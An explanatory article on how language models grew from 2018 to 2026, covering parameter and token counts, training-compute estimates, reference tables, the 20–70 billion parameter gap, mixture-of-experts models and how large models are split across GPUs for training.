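# Growth of language models from 2018 to 2023: parameters, training tokens, capabilities and access

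## What parameters, training tokens and compute measure

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words "The capital of France is", a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris" and almost none to "banana". For decades, language models were mainly components of speech recognisers and translation systems. Between 2018 and 2023, they became general-purpose systems that answer questions and write prose and code. Over the same period, the largest published models grew from about a hundred million parameters to more than five hundred billion.

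Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Training tokens are the pieces of text that the model processes during training, and training compute is the amount of arithmetic that training takes. Different ways of counting can change a published figure by a factor of two or more, so comparisons between models depend on the definitions used.

### Next-token training

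Most of these models learn by predicting what comes next in a text. The AI company OpenAI published an early example, now called GPT-1, in June 2018. It was trained on BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books. For training, the text is split into tokens, and at every position in a passage the model uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Training then changes the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because it already contains the right answer at every position.

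Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, wrote the goal as a sum over the whole corpus, which training makes as large as it can:

Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the model can take into account, and Θ stands for the parameters. The loss is the same quantity with its sign reversed, averaged over the tokens. A token has a loss of 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half and 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred, so lower is better. Papers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. GPT-1 reached a perplexity of 18.4 on BooksCorpus, a loss of about 2.9. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 18 or so tokens, including the right one, would score the same. Loss cannot reach zero, because most passages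 have more than one reasonable continuation. Two losses are comparable only if they come from the same test text, divided into tokens in the same way.

Training adjusts the parameters in steps. In each step, the forward pass computes the model's predictions for a batch of passages. The backward pass then calculates, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss and by how much, and the training program shifts each parameter accordingly. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports batches of 3.2 million tokens for the largest model. At that size, training on 300 billion tokens takes about 94,000 steps. After training, a program can generate text by drawing a token from the model's probabilities, adding it to the passage and repeating.

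Language models are trained only to predict text, but predicting it well draws on many skills. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) cites a remark, found in the web pages that OpenAI collected to train GPT-2, that the word "perfume" is somewhat better in French, followed by "parfum". A model that predicts "parfum" there has done a small piece of translation. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes GPT-2's range of abilities to demonstrations like this that occur naturally in varied text.

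### Tokens

A token is usually a word or part of a word. No list of whole words covers every name, misspelling and web address. Single bytes can represent any text, but in 2019 byte-level models predicted large collections of text less well than word-level models. GPT-2 used a compromise called byte pair encoding. The procedure starts with the 256 possible bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a body of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new symbol, and repeats. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces. Unmodified, the procedure wasted entries on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so the GPT-2 team barred most merges between different kinds of character. The final vocabulary had 50,257 tokens.

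*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports that a large collection of web pages contained 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens under the paper's tokenization scheme, or about 1.4 tokens per word. This ratio varies with the vocabulary. BERT's had 30,000 entries and GPT-1's came from 40,000 merges, so equal token counts for two models need not mean equal amounts of text. Compute depends on the number of tokens processed during training, which includes repeated passes over the same text, rather than on the size of the corpus.

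### Parameters

All the models discussed here whose designs are public are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from other tokens into each list, and a feed-forward step then transforms each list separately. Both steps consist mainly of multiplying the lists by matrices, which are large grids of numbers whose entries are the model's parameters.

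This makes the total easy to work out. If each list has d entries, a standard attention step uses four matrices of d × d entries, and the feed-forward step uses two of d × 4d. That comes to 12d² per layer, so the layers together hold about

12 × (number of layers) × d²

parameters. GPT-3 has 96 layers and lists of 12,288 entries, which gives 173.9 billion. The rest are embeddings, the stored lists from which the computation starts: one for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and one for each of the 2,048 positions in a passage, some 0.64 billion numbers in all. The sum is 174.6 billion, which everyone rounds to 175.

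Embeddings make up a negligible share of GPT-3's parameters but more than a quarter of the 117 million in GPT-1, which has 12 layers and lists of 768 entries. Kaplan and colleagues excluded embeddings from their counts partly for this reason. They also found that performance seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as model size when embeddings were counted, but that models of quite different depths followed a single trend when they were not. Developers mostly announce the total including embeddings, which makes little difference for large models. Parameter counts are more misleading for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Their totals overstate how much computation they do compared with dense models, which use all their parameters.

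### BERT and masked words

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, October 2018) describes a Google model trained to fill in words hidden in the middle of a passage. If "went" is hidden in "the man went to the store", BERT can use the words on both sides to predict it, while GPT-1 could use only "the man". A generative model has to be trained to predict each word from only the earlier ones, because there are no later words to use when it writes.

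BERT learned to predict a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens in its training text. The training procedure replaced 80% of these with a blank marker and 10% with random words, and left 10% unchanged. This mixture reduced the mismatch between training and later tasks, in which the blank marker never appears. BERT also learned to judge whether one passage followed another in the original text. To adapt BERT to a task, an engineer adds a small output layer and continues training on labelled examples, such as questions with their answers marked in a text. This further training is called fine-tuning.

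BERT does not write running text as GPT models do, but using the context on both sides of a word improved its reading comprehension. Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right version of their smaller model on the same data, without the task of predicting whether one passage follows another. It scored 77.8 out of 100 on a test of finding answers in Wikipedia articles, compared with 87.9 for the masked version under the same conditions.

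Histories of model growth put BERT near the start of the same series as GPT. This is reasonable because both are transformers, so their parameters and compute mean much the same thing. The smaller version of BERT has 110 million parameters, chosen to match GPT-1, and BERT-Large has 340 million. Accuracy rose with size on all four of the tasks compared, including one with only 3,600 labelled examples. Devlin and colleagues believed they were the first to show convincingly that "extreme model sizes" help on very small tasks. Brown and colleagues later placed BERT between GPT-1 and GPT-2 in the line that led to GPT-3.

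The number of tokens seen is harder to compare across models because GPT-1 makes a prediction at every position, while BERT makes one at only 15% of positions. Training on 100 billion tokens therefore gives BERT about 15 billion predictions to learn from, though each draws on more context.

### Training compute

In a dense model, each parameter takes part once in processing each token: the program multiplies some number by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum. That is two arithmetic operations, so for a model of N parameters the forward pass costs about 2N operations per token. The backward pass has to find out how the loss depends on every parameter, and also how it depends on every intermediate result, so that the calculation can continue down to the layer beneath. Each of these costs roughly as much as the forward pass, which adds 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes

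C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations. Engineers write FLOP, for floating-point operations, and the formula has become the usual way to estimate the training compute of a dense model.

Training GPT-3 took about 6 × 174.6 billion operations per token, or a little over a trillion. For 300 billion tokens, the total is 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. A more convenient unit for such large numbers is the petaFLOP/s-day, the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second. It equals 10¹⁵ × 86,400, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days, so a machine running steadily at one petaFLOP per second would have needed almost ten years to train it.

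The formula leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another in the attention step, which involve no parameters. By Kaplan and colleagues' method of counting, these add at most 4.8 billion operations per token to GPT-3's forward pass of 349 billion, or 1.4%. The share is larger in narrow models that process long passages. Brown and colleagues say it is usually below 10% for the models they compared.

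Some designs need a different multiplier. In T5, a 2019 Google model, one half processes the input and the other generates the output. Each token passes through only one half, so Brown and colleagues counted 3 operations per parameter per token. For the largest version, with 11 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, they calculated 382 petaFLOP/s-days of compute.

Compute can also be estimated from the hardware. OpenAI estimated that GPT-1 took 0.96 petaFLOP/s-days, based on 8 graphics processors running for 30 days at a third of their top speed of 12 trillion operations per second each. Published accounts of GPT-1's training tokens differ, and this estimate helps to choose between them. Radford and colleagues reported 100 passes over BooksCorpus in their GPT-1 paper. The corpus holds about 800 million words, so 100 passes come to 80 billion words, or perhaps 110 billion tokens. Devlin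 and colleagues instead describe a million steps of 32,000 words, or only 32 billion words. The formula gives 0.65 to 0.9 petaFLOP/s-days for 80 to 110 billion tokens, and about 0.26 for 32 billion. OpenAI's estimate fits the 100 passes much better, although its assumption of one-third utilisation is rough.

Hardware figures also need care because a single training run can yield several different totals. Megatron-Turing NLG, a model of 530 billion parameters that Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021, took about 9,900 petaFLOP/s-days by the formula. Its chips repeated the forward pass during the backward pass to save memory, and counting that repeated work raises the total to about 13,000. Multiplying the run's roughly three million processor-hours by the chips' top speed gives nearly 39,000, but most of that capacity did not go to useful arithmetic.

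### Reference figures for 18 models

Models trained with similar compute can differ greatly in parameters and training tokens. The version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters took about 55 petaFLOP/s-days. RoBERTa-Large, a refinement of BERT with only 355 million parameters, took about 49 because it processed 2 trillion tokens, while the GPT-3 model processed 300 billion. That is roughly 110 tokens per parameter for the GPT-3 model and 5,600 for RoBERTa-Large.

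In the table, compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, except for GPT-1, which uses OpenAI's hardware estimate, and T5-11B, which uses a multiplier of 3 instead of 6. "Undisclosed" marks figures the developer did not publish.

| Model | Date | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Tokens seen (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Compute (petaFLOP/s-days) | First form of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
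| GPT-1 | Jun 2018 | OpenAI | 0.117 | 80–110 (estimate) | 700–950 | 0.96 | Public weights |
| BERT-Large | Oct 2018 | Google | 0.34 | 128 (disputed) | 380 | 3.0 | Public weights |
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | OpenAI | 1.5 | Undisclosed | Unknown | Undisclosed | Staged release, smallest version first |
| Megatron-LM | Sep 2019 | Nvidia | 8.3 | 157 | 19 | 91 | Public code, no full-size weights |
| T5-11B | Oct 2019 | Google | 11 | 1,000 | 91 | 382 | Public weights |
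| Turing-NLG | Feb 2020 | Microsoft | 17 | 157 | 9 | 190 | Private demonstration |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OpenAI | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 3,640 | API with waitlist |
| Jurassic-1 | Aug 2021 | AI21 Labs | 178 | 300 | 1.7 | 3,700 | API |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Oct 2021 | Microsoft, Nvidia | 530 | 270 | 0.5 | 9,900 | None |
| Gopher | Dec 2021 | DeepMind | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 5,800 | None |
| LaMDA | Jan 2022 | Google | 137 | 168 (disputed) | 1.2 | 1,600 | None |
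| Chinchilla | Mar 2022 | DeepMind | 70 | 1,400 | 20 | 6,800 | None |
| PaLM | Apr 2022 | Google | 540 | 780 | 1.4 | 29,300 | None |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | Meta | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 3,650 | Weights on request, for researchers |
| BLOOM | Jul 2022 | BigScience | 176 | 366 | 2.1 | 4,500 | Open weights |
| LLaMA-65B | Feb 2023 | Meta | 65 | 1,400 | 22 | 6,300 | Weights on request, for researchers |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | OpenAI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Unknown | Undisclosed | Paid chatbot; API with waitlist |
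| Llama 2 70B | Jul 2023 | Meta | 70 | 2,000 | 29 | 9,700 | Open weights |

BERT-Large has the least certain token count. Devlin and colleagues report a million steps of 128,000 tokens, or 128 billion in total. Brown and colleagues used 250 billion tokens and a slightly higher parameter count, 355 million, and estimated training compute at 6.2 petaFLOP/s-days, twice the figure in the table. The true token count may be lower than either, because Devlin and colleagues also report using sequences of 128 tokens instead of 512 for nine tenths of the steps. If each batch still held 256 sequences, the model saw only about 43 billion tokens.

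OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text, probably around 10 billion tokens, but did not publish how many passes the training made over that text. *Megatron-LM* (2019) describes a model similar to GPT-2 but more than five times its size. That model and Turing-NLG each trained for 300,000 steps of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, which gives about 157 billion tokens for each model.

The sizes and token counts from GPT-3 to Chinchilla match those in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Chinchilla. The paper gives Gopher's compute as 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 6,700 petaFLOP/s-days. The formula gives an eighth less, which is an ordinary difference between two methods of counting. The difference for LaMDA is unusually large. An estimate from Google's hardware and training time comes to about 4,100 petaFLOP/s-days, which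 would imply some 430 billion tokens, so the 168 billion in the table may well be too low.

OPT-175B was trained on 300 billion tokens, but its corpus held only about 180 billion, so some of the text was repeated. The numerical columns have no figures for GPT-4 because OpenAI did not publish its size or the amount of text or computing used to train it.

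## How parameter counts grew

The parameter counts of the largest dense language models rose very fast until GPT-3 and much more slowly afterwards. Google published BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, in October 2018. OpenAI published GPT-3, with 175 billion, 19 months later in May 2020. This was an increase of about 515-fold, or a doubling about every two months. The highest count only tripled over the next 23 months, doubling about every 14 months, and reached 540 billion with Google's PaLM in April 2022.

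### The largest dense models

| Model | Date | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Increase over the previous record | Months since the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | Jun 2018 | OpenAI | 0.117 | – | – |
| BERT-Large | Oct 2018 | Google | 0.34 | 2.9× | 4 |
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | OpenAI | 1.5 | 4.4× | 4 |
| Megatron-LM | Sep 2019 | Nvidia | 8.3 | 5.5× | 7 |
| T5-11B | Oct 2019 | Google | 11 | 1.3× | 1 |
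| Turing-NLG | Feb 2020 | Microsoft | 17 | 1.5× | 4 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OpenAI | 175 | 10.3× | 3 |
| HyperCLOVA | May 2021 | Naver | 204 | 1.2× | 12 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Oct 2021 | Inspur | 245 | 1.2× | 5 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Oct 2021 | Microsoft, Nvidia | 530 | 2.2× | Less than 1 |
| PaLM | Apr 2022 | Google | 540 | 1.02× | 6 |

HyperCLOVA is a Korean model and Yuan 1.0 is a Chinese one. Jurassic-1, with 178 billion parameters, was slightly larger than GPT-3 but never held the record, because Naver had announced the larger HyperCLOVA three months earlier. The table leaves out models run only to test training speed, such as the trillion-parameter dense transformer that Nvidia engineers ran on 3,072 graphics processors in 2021 but did not train to completion.

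GPT-3's tenfold step is nearly twice as large as any other in the table, so how much growth appears to slow depends a good deal on whether that step counts in the early or the late period. If the early period ends with Turing-NLG instead of GPT-3, the record parameter count doubled every 2.8 months before February 2020 and every 5.2 months from then until PaLM. Growth still slowed, but by a factor of about two instead of seven.

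Small differences in counting matter much less. With Brown and colleagues' count of 355 million parameters for BERT-Large, the growth to GPT-3 would be 493-fold. A difference in vocabulary size may explain their higher count. BERT-Large has 24 layers and represents each token with 1,024 numbers, so its layers hold about 302 million parameters, and embeddings for 30,000 tokens add another 31 million. RoBERTa-Large has the same layers but a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which brings it to roughly 355 million, the figure Brown and colleagues gave for both models.

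### Growth rates across 238 systems

A single project can shift the record for parameter count. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader picture, with parameter counts for 238 notable machine learning systems from the 1950s to 2022, including systems for vision and games as well as language. A system qualified if it had more than 1,000 citations, recognised historical importance, a record result on a relevant benchmark, or an important practical use, for example in a search engine. When a paper described several sizes of a model, the dataset includes only the largest.

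The study fitted straight lines to the logarithm of model size against date. Growth at a constant percentage rate appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the line's slope is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) by which models grow each year.

| Period and group | Systems | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2018, all | 109 | 0.1 | 39 months | 0.62 |
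| 2018–2022, all | 129 | 0.9 | 4.2 months | 0.31 |
| 2018–2022, up to 20 billion parameters | 102 | 0.5 | 8 months | 0.25 |
| 2018–2022, 70 billion parameters or more | 27 | 0 | No trend | 0.00 |

R² is the share of the variation in (logarithmic) size that the date accounts for. After 2018 it is only 0.31, because notable systems of every size appeared at around the same time. The doubling time of about four months is an average trend, and individual systems vary widely around it.

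The record parameter count for dense language models happens to have grown at almost the same rate. It rose by 3.2 orders of magnitude in the three and a half years from BERT-Large to PaLM, or 0.9 a year, but 2.7 of those 3.2 came in the first 19 months. A single trend line through the whole period hides this slowdown. Villalobos and colleagues thought that two separate trends might describe the data better. In their reading, most models continued the earlier growth at a faster rate, while a new group of very large models appeared in 2020 and then stopped growing. They warned that splitting so few systems by both date and size risks reading patterns into noise. The uncertainty range for growth among the 27 largest systems is −0.4 to +0.2 orders of magnitude a year, so moderate growth remains possible.

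Before 2018, model size grew at about 0.1 orders of magnitude a year in every field the study examined. Growth then sped up most in language models and in a mixed category that included speech and drawing, even excluding the very largest systems. Vision models grew at a moderate pace, and growth in game-playing systems slowed. Earlier work had found a similar acceleration in training compute around 2015, three years before the one in model size. Villalobos and colleagues suggested that the later date reflects the shift towards large language models, which have many parameters relative to their training compute.

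### The gap between 20 and 70 billion parameters

Very few models published after 2020 had between 20 and 70 billion parameters. Derek Jones pointed out this scarcity before a 2022 study named it the parameter gap. The gap opened with GPT-3, which was ten times the size of the next largest language model, Turing-NLG. In 2021, FLAN, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, narrowed the gap to a factor of eight. In early 2022, Chinchilla lowered the gap's upper edge to 70 billion, and GPT-NeoX-20B, from the research collective EleutherAI, raised its lower edge to 20 billion.

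To find out whether chance could produce such a gap, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that sizes follow a steady exponential trend with random scatter:

log s = βt + ε

Here s is the size of a system, t its date, β the growth rate and ε a random error drawn from a normal distribution. They fitted β and the spread of ε to the real data, then drew 238 artificial sizes at the real publication dates. In each artificial dataset, they measured the widest gap that had at least ten systems on each side. After 10,000 repetitions, they estimated the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at around one in 100,000.

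That number overstates the evidence. Ten thousand repetitions are too few to measure such a small probability directly, and the model uses one growth rate for the whole period, although the same study found that growth sped up in 2018. When the study tested each field separately, the results were much weaker. The probability was 0.02 for the 71 language models, 12 of which lay above the gap, and 0.23 for the mixed category, where chance could easily explain the gap. The gap was probably real, but only among language models.

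This size range was also never empty. PaLM had a version with 62 billion parameters, FLAN one with 68 billion and HyperCLOVA one with 39 billion, but the dataset included only the largest model from each paper. Anthropic had trained a model with 52 billion parameters that did not meet the criteria for notability. Developers could clearly build models of this size, but it is unclear why they so rarely made one the main model in a paper.

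One possible reason is that training a model beyond about 20 billion parameters requires splitting it across several servers, which takes extra engineering effort. A developer who has done that work may as well build a much larger model. The threshold exists, but the practitioners Villalobos and colleagues consulted did not describe it as a major factor in their decisions. There was a related limit on running a finished model, since one graphics processor could hold 20 billion parameters but not 40 billion. EleutherAI gave this as its reason for stopping at 20 billion. Yet Meta and BigScience, which also wanted to make large models widely available, built models of about 175 billion parameters that needed many processors to run.

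Jones had suggested that models above 50 billion parameters needed specially built supercomputers, but most of the large models used types of chip that anyone could rent from a cloud provider. Unequal budgets do not explain the gap well either. Google, Microsoft and DeepMind published models both below and above it, so a shortage of money cannot have stopped them from building models of the sizes in between.

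The study found most support for competition as the explanation. GPT-3 had shown that scale brought better results, so a developer who wanted to set a record in general text generation had to build a model at least as large or find a new idea. Most models above the gap set records in English or Chinese text generation. Those below it more often introduced new algorithms or served other purposes, such as Arabic text or Japanese dialogue. The main objection is that no gap followed Word2Vec, a system from the 2010s that represents words as lists of numbers, even though it was also about ten times larger than earlier language systems. Villalobos and colleagues thought the much higher cost of training after 2020 might account for the difference, but they were not confident that competition explained the whole gap.

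The gap closed within a year. Meta released LLaMA-65B in February 2023. In March, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi followed with a 40-billion-parameter model and Bloomberg with a 50-billion-parameter one. This fits the competitive explanation, because Chinchilla had by then outperformed models several times its size, and developers no longer needed a model larger than GPT-3 to compete with it.

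### How mixture-of-experts models reach a trillion parameters

Google had published mixture-of-experts models with more than a trillion parameters before PaLM. Switch Transformer reached 1.6 trillion in January 2021, and GLaM had 1.16 trillion that December. An earlier mixture-of-experts model, the translation model GShard, had over 600 billion in 2020.

A dense transformer layer has 12d² parameters, where d is the length of the list of numbers representing a token. The attention step has 4d² of them and the feed-forward step has 8d². A mixture-of-experts layer keeps the attention step but replaces the single feed-forward network with many, called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token. The token passes only through the experts with the highest scores, and the layer combines their outputs. GShard sends each token to two experts, and Switch Transformer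 sends each token to one.

If a model has 64 experts in every layer, each the size of the original feed-forward network, each layer holds 4d² + 64 × 8d² = 516d² parameters, or 43 times the 12d² of the dense version. A token that passes through two experts uses only 4d² + 2 × 8d² = 20d² of them, so it needs only about two thirds more computation than in the dense version. With one expert per token, the computation would hardly change.

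Developers of mixture-of-experts models usually report both the total number of parameters and the number active for each token. GLaM has 1.16 trillion parameters and uses about 97 billion of them on a token. It has almost seven times as many parameters as GPT-3 but does only slightly more than half as much arithmetic per token. The formula for training compute should therefore use the active count, because the total would overstate GLaM's compute by a factor of twelve.

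Grouping mixture-of-experts models with other models can distort a trend. Villalobos and colleagues found that language models above the gap appeared to be getting smaller over time. The decline came from GShard and Switch Transformer, two early and very large mixture-of-experts models, and the trend was flat without them.

Total parameters still matter because the computers that run a mixture-of-experts model have to store every expert, any of which may be needed for the next token. The total count also predicts how much a model knows better than the active count does. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested language models on 1,400 factual questions, from common knowledge to very obscure facts. Among 41 mixture-of-experts models of known size, the total parameter count accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and the active count for only 41%. This makes sense if facts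 are spread over all the experts, including those that a particular token does not use. A mixture-of-experts model thus computes about as much as a dense model of its active size but remembers about as much as a larger one, so no single conversion between the two kinds works for every purpose.

Reported figures also vary slightly between sources. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). A survey, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), lists 1.04 trillion and 32.6 billion. The survey gives no active count for GShard because developers had no common way of reporting one.

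### Smaller models from 2022 to 2024

After PaLM, developers stopped competing to build the largest dense model. Shortly before it appeared, Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that a smaller model trained on more text could perform better for the same compute. Their model, Chinchilla, had a quarter of Gopher's parameters. Meta followed with LLaMA-65B and Llama 2 70B in 2023, and Google's PaLM 2 reportedly had 340 billion parameters, fewer than the original PaLM. Meta's largest dense model, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, was also smaller than PaLM.

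Small models also improved quickly. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, scored above 67% on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, about 18 times fewer, could score above 60%. Scientific American reported a 142-fold reduction over the same two years, based on a comparison that wrongly listed a model with 540 billion parameters as the smallest to score above 60% in 2022.

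The leading commercial models seem to have shrunk too, though their developers had mostly stopped publishing sizes. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. For GPT-4, Erdil used a figure of 1.8 trillion, which OpenAI has never confirmed.

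The estimates are based on speed and price. A larger model needs more computation to produce each token, so it is slower and more expensive to run. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 but $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also produced 100 to 150 tokens per second, compared with at most 55 for GPT-4 Turbo. Erdil used a model of hardware costs to estimate that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth of GPT-4's size, and said this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. The figure for Claude was closer to a guess. Prices also depend on profit margins and software improvements, but evidence from models with published sizes supported the estimates. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, both outperformed the original GPT-4 on a combined index of benchmarks.

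Growing demand was one reason developers turned to smaller models. A developer pays to train a model once but pays to run it for every user, and use grew enormously after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Training a smaller model for longer than was compute-optimal became worthwhile because the savings from running it outweighed the extra training cost. Developers could also train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, a method called distillation. Erdil thought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had both probably been made this way.

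Models that reason at length before answering gave developers more reason to keep parameter counts down, since they may produce ten hidden tokens for each one the user sees. Synthetic training text, written by other models, gave developers another way to use compute without adding parameters. Erdil expected the shrinking to stop, because the change in scaling laws could happen only once and demand was unlikely to jump so sharply again. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would be larger than GPT-4.

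### Model sizes in 2026

Total parameter counts have grown again among models with published sizes. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). Both numbers are about three times those of Kimi K2 a year earlier. Each token passes through 16 of 896 experts (1.8%), but 3.7% of all parameters are active because every token also uses parts of the model outside those experts. Moonshot's announcement, Kimi (2026), described K3 as the first open model of this size. Alibaba's Qwen3.8, whose weights came out in August, has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active.

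Kimi K3 has five times as many parameters as PaLM but uses a fifth as many on each token. Growth rates that span dense models such as PaLM and sparse ones such as Kimi K3 therefore depend almost entirely on what they count. According to Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up*, the analyst firm Omdia found that the largest models grew more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021 but had grown by only about 5% a year since. Total parameters grew by about 11% a year from Switch Transformer to Kimi K3, and by 42% a year from the dense Megatron-Turing NLG of October 2021 to Kimi K3. Parameters used per token fell by four fifths between Megatron-Turing NLG and Kimi K3.

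Elon Musk's company xAI has disclosed some sizes for its closed models, which have both risen and fallen. In November 2025 Musk said that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the base of Grok 3 and Grok 4, implying 3 trillion for the older models, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese news article. By June 2026 the company had finished training Grok V9-Medium, with 1.5 trillion parameters. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) put this at about three times the size of the model then in production, which must have had around 500 billion. Musk also said in April that models of 6 and 10 trillion were in training, but Grok 5 had not appeared by early December.

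When companies don't publish parameter counts, outsiders have to estimate them. Li used the factual questions to do this, reasoning that a model needs parameters to store facts it cannot work out. Across 93 open models, scores rose by about 16 percentage points with every tenfold increase in size. Li could therefore estimate a closed model's size from its score.

The first version of the paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. A critique, *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that about a tenth of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the code rounded negative scores up to zero, although the paper said it did not. The rounding raised the scores of small models, which guess wrongly more often, and so inflated the size estimates for large ones. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, which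 the critique did not consider reliable either. Li agreed in reply that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

A revised version of the paper estimates GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Only two of the open models used to set the scale have more than about a trillion parameters, so the true uncertainty is probably wider. Refusals also distort the results. Estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributed the drop to the later model declining to answer more often. As a rough check, the method gives about 2 trillion parameters for both Grok 3 and Grok 4, while Musk's statement implies 3 trillion.

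## How models too large for one chip were trained

Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters, on Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs). Each A100 had 80 gigabytes of memory and a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second (312 teraFLOP/s). Training needed more than 10,000 gigabytes of memory, and one A100 at top speed would have taken 87 years to do the arithmetic. The engineers therefore had to divide the model and its training text among thousands of GPUs without leaving many of them idle.

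### Memory during training

*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary et al., 2022) counts 20 bytes of memory for each parameter. The training program stores every parameter twice, as a 2-byte number for fast multiplication and a 4-byte number for accuracy. It also stores the parameter's gradient, which the backward pass computes, in both sizes. Adam, the procedure that turns gradients into updates, needs two more 4-byte numbers per parameter. For 530 billion parameters, the total is 10.6 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 133 A100s with 80 gigabytes each.

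The backward pass also needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) derives a formula for their size. By that formula, a single sequence of 2,048 tokens produces about 430 gigabytes of activations in a model of this shape. Megatron-Turing's engineers stored only the inputs to each layer, which take 8.8 gigabytes per sequence, and recomputed the rest during the backward pass. Repeating the forward pass in this way adds a third to the arithmetic. In Korthikanti and colleagues' own training runs, it added 30–40% to the running time.

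Even the layer inputs for a full batch of 1,920 sequences would take 16.9 terabytes of memory. The program therefore works through the batch in small pieces called micro-batches. It adds up their gradients, frees the memory after each piece and updates the parameters once at the end.

### Data parallelism

Data parallelism is the simplest way to use many processors. Every worker has a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the batch. The workers then add their gradients together and all make the same update, so the copies stay identical. A worker may be one GPU or a group of GPUs with one copy split among them.

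Workers exchange gradients only once per batch, so communication adds little time. Korthikanti and colleagues measured 37.8 seconds per batch for one copy of a 530-billion-parameter model. Eight copies took 39.2 seconds to process eight times as much text.

Data parallelism alone does not help a large model fit on one chip, because every worker needs a full copy of the model. It also limits the number of copies that can be used, because each needs at least one sequence per batch, and very large batches can make the trained model worse.

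A variant of data parallelism called ZeRO saves memory by dividing the parameters, gradients and values stored by the Adam optimizer among the workers, which must then exchange the pieces they need. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) tested it on a model of 530 billion parameters in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*. They estimated that training on 300 billion tokens would take 137 days with 1,120 GPUs and 140 days with 2,240, so doubling the number of GPUs would not have shortened training. Their own system, which combined data, tensor and pipeline parallelism, would have needed 42 days on 2,240 GPUs. They thought that adding tensor parallelism to ZeRO might improve its performance, but they did not test the combination.

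### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across GPUs. The feed-forward step multiplies its input by a matrix A, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix B. If each GPU holds some of the columns of A, it can compute some of the intermediate numbers completely and apply the function to them immediately. Splitting A by rows would give each GPU only partial sums. The GPUs would have to add these together before applying the function, because applying a nonlinear function to a sum gives a different answer from applying it to each part and adding the results.

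Each GPU holds some of the columns of matrix A and the matching rows of matrix B. The GPUs add their outputs together only at the end of the step. Attention is easier to divide because it already consists of units, called heads, that work independently. The GPUs combine their results four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass.

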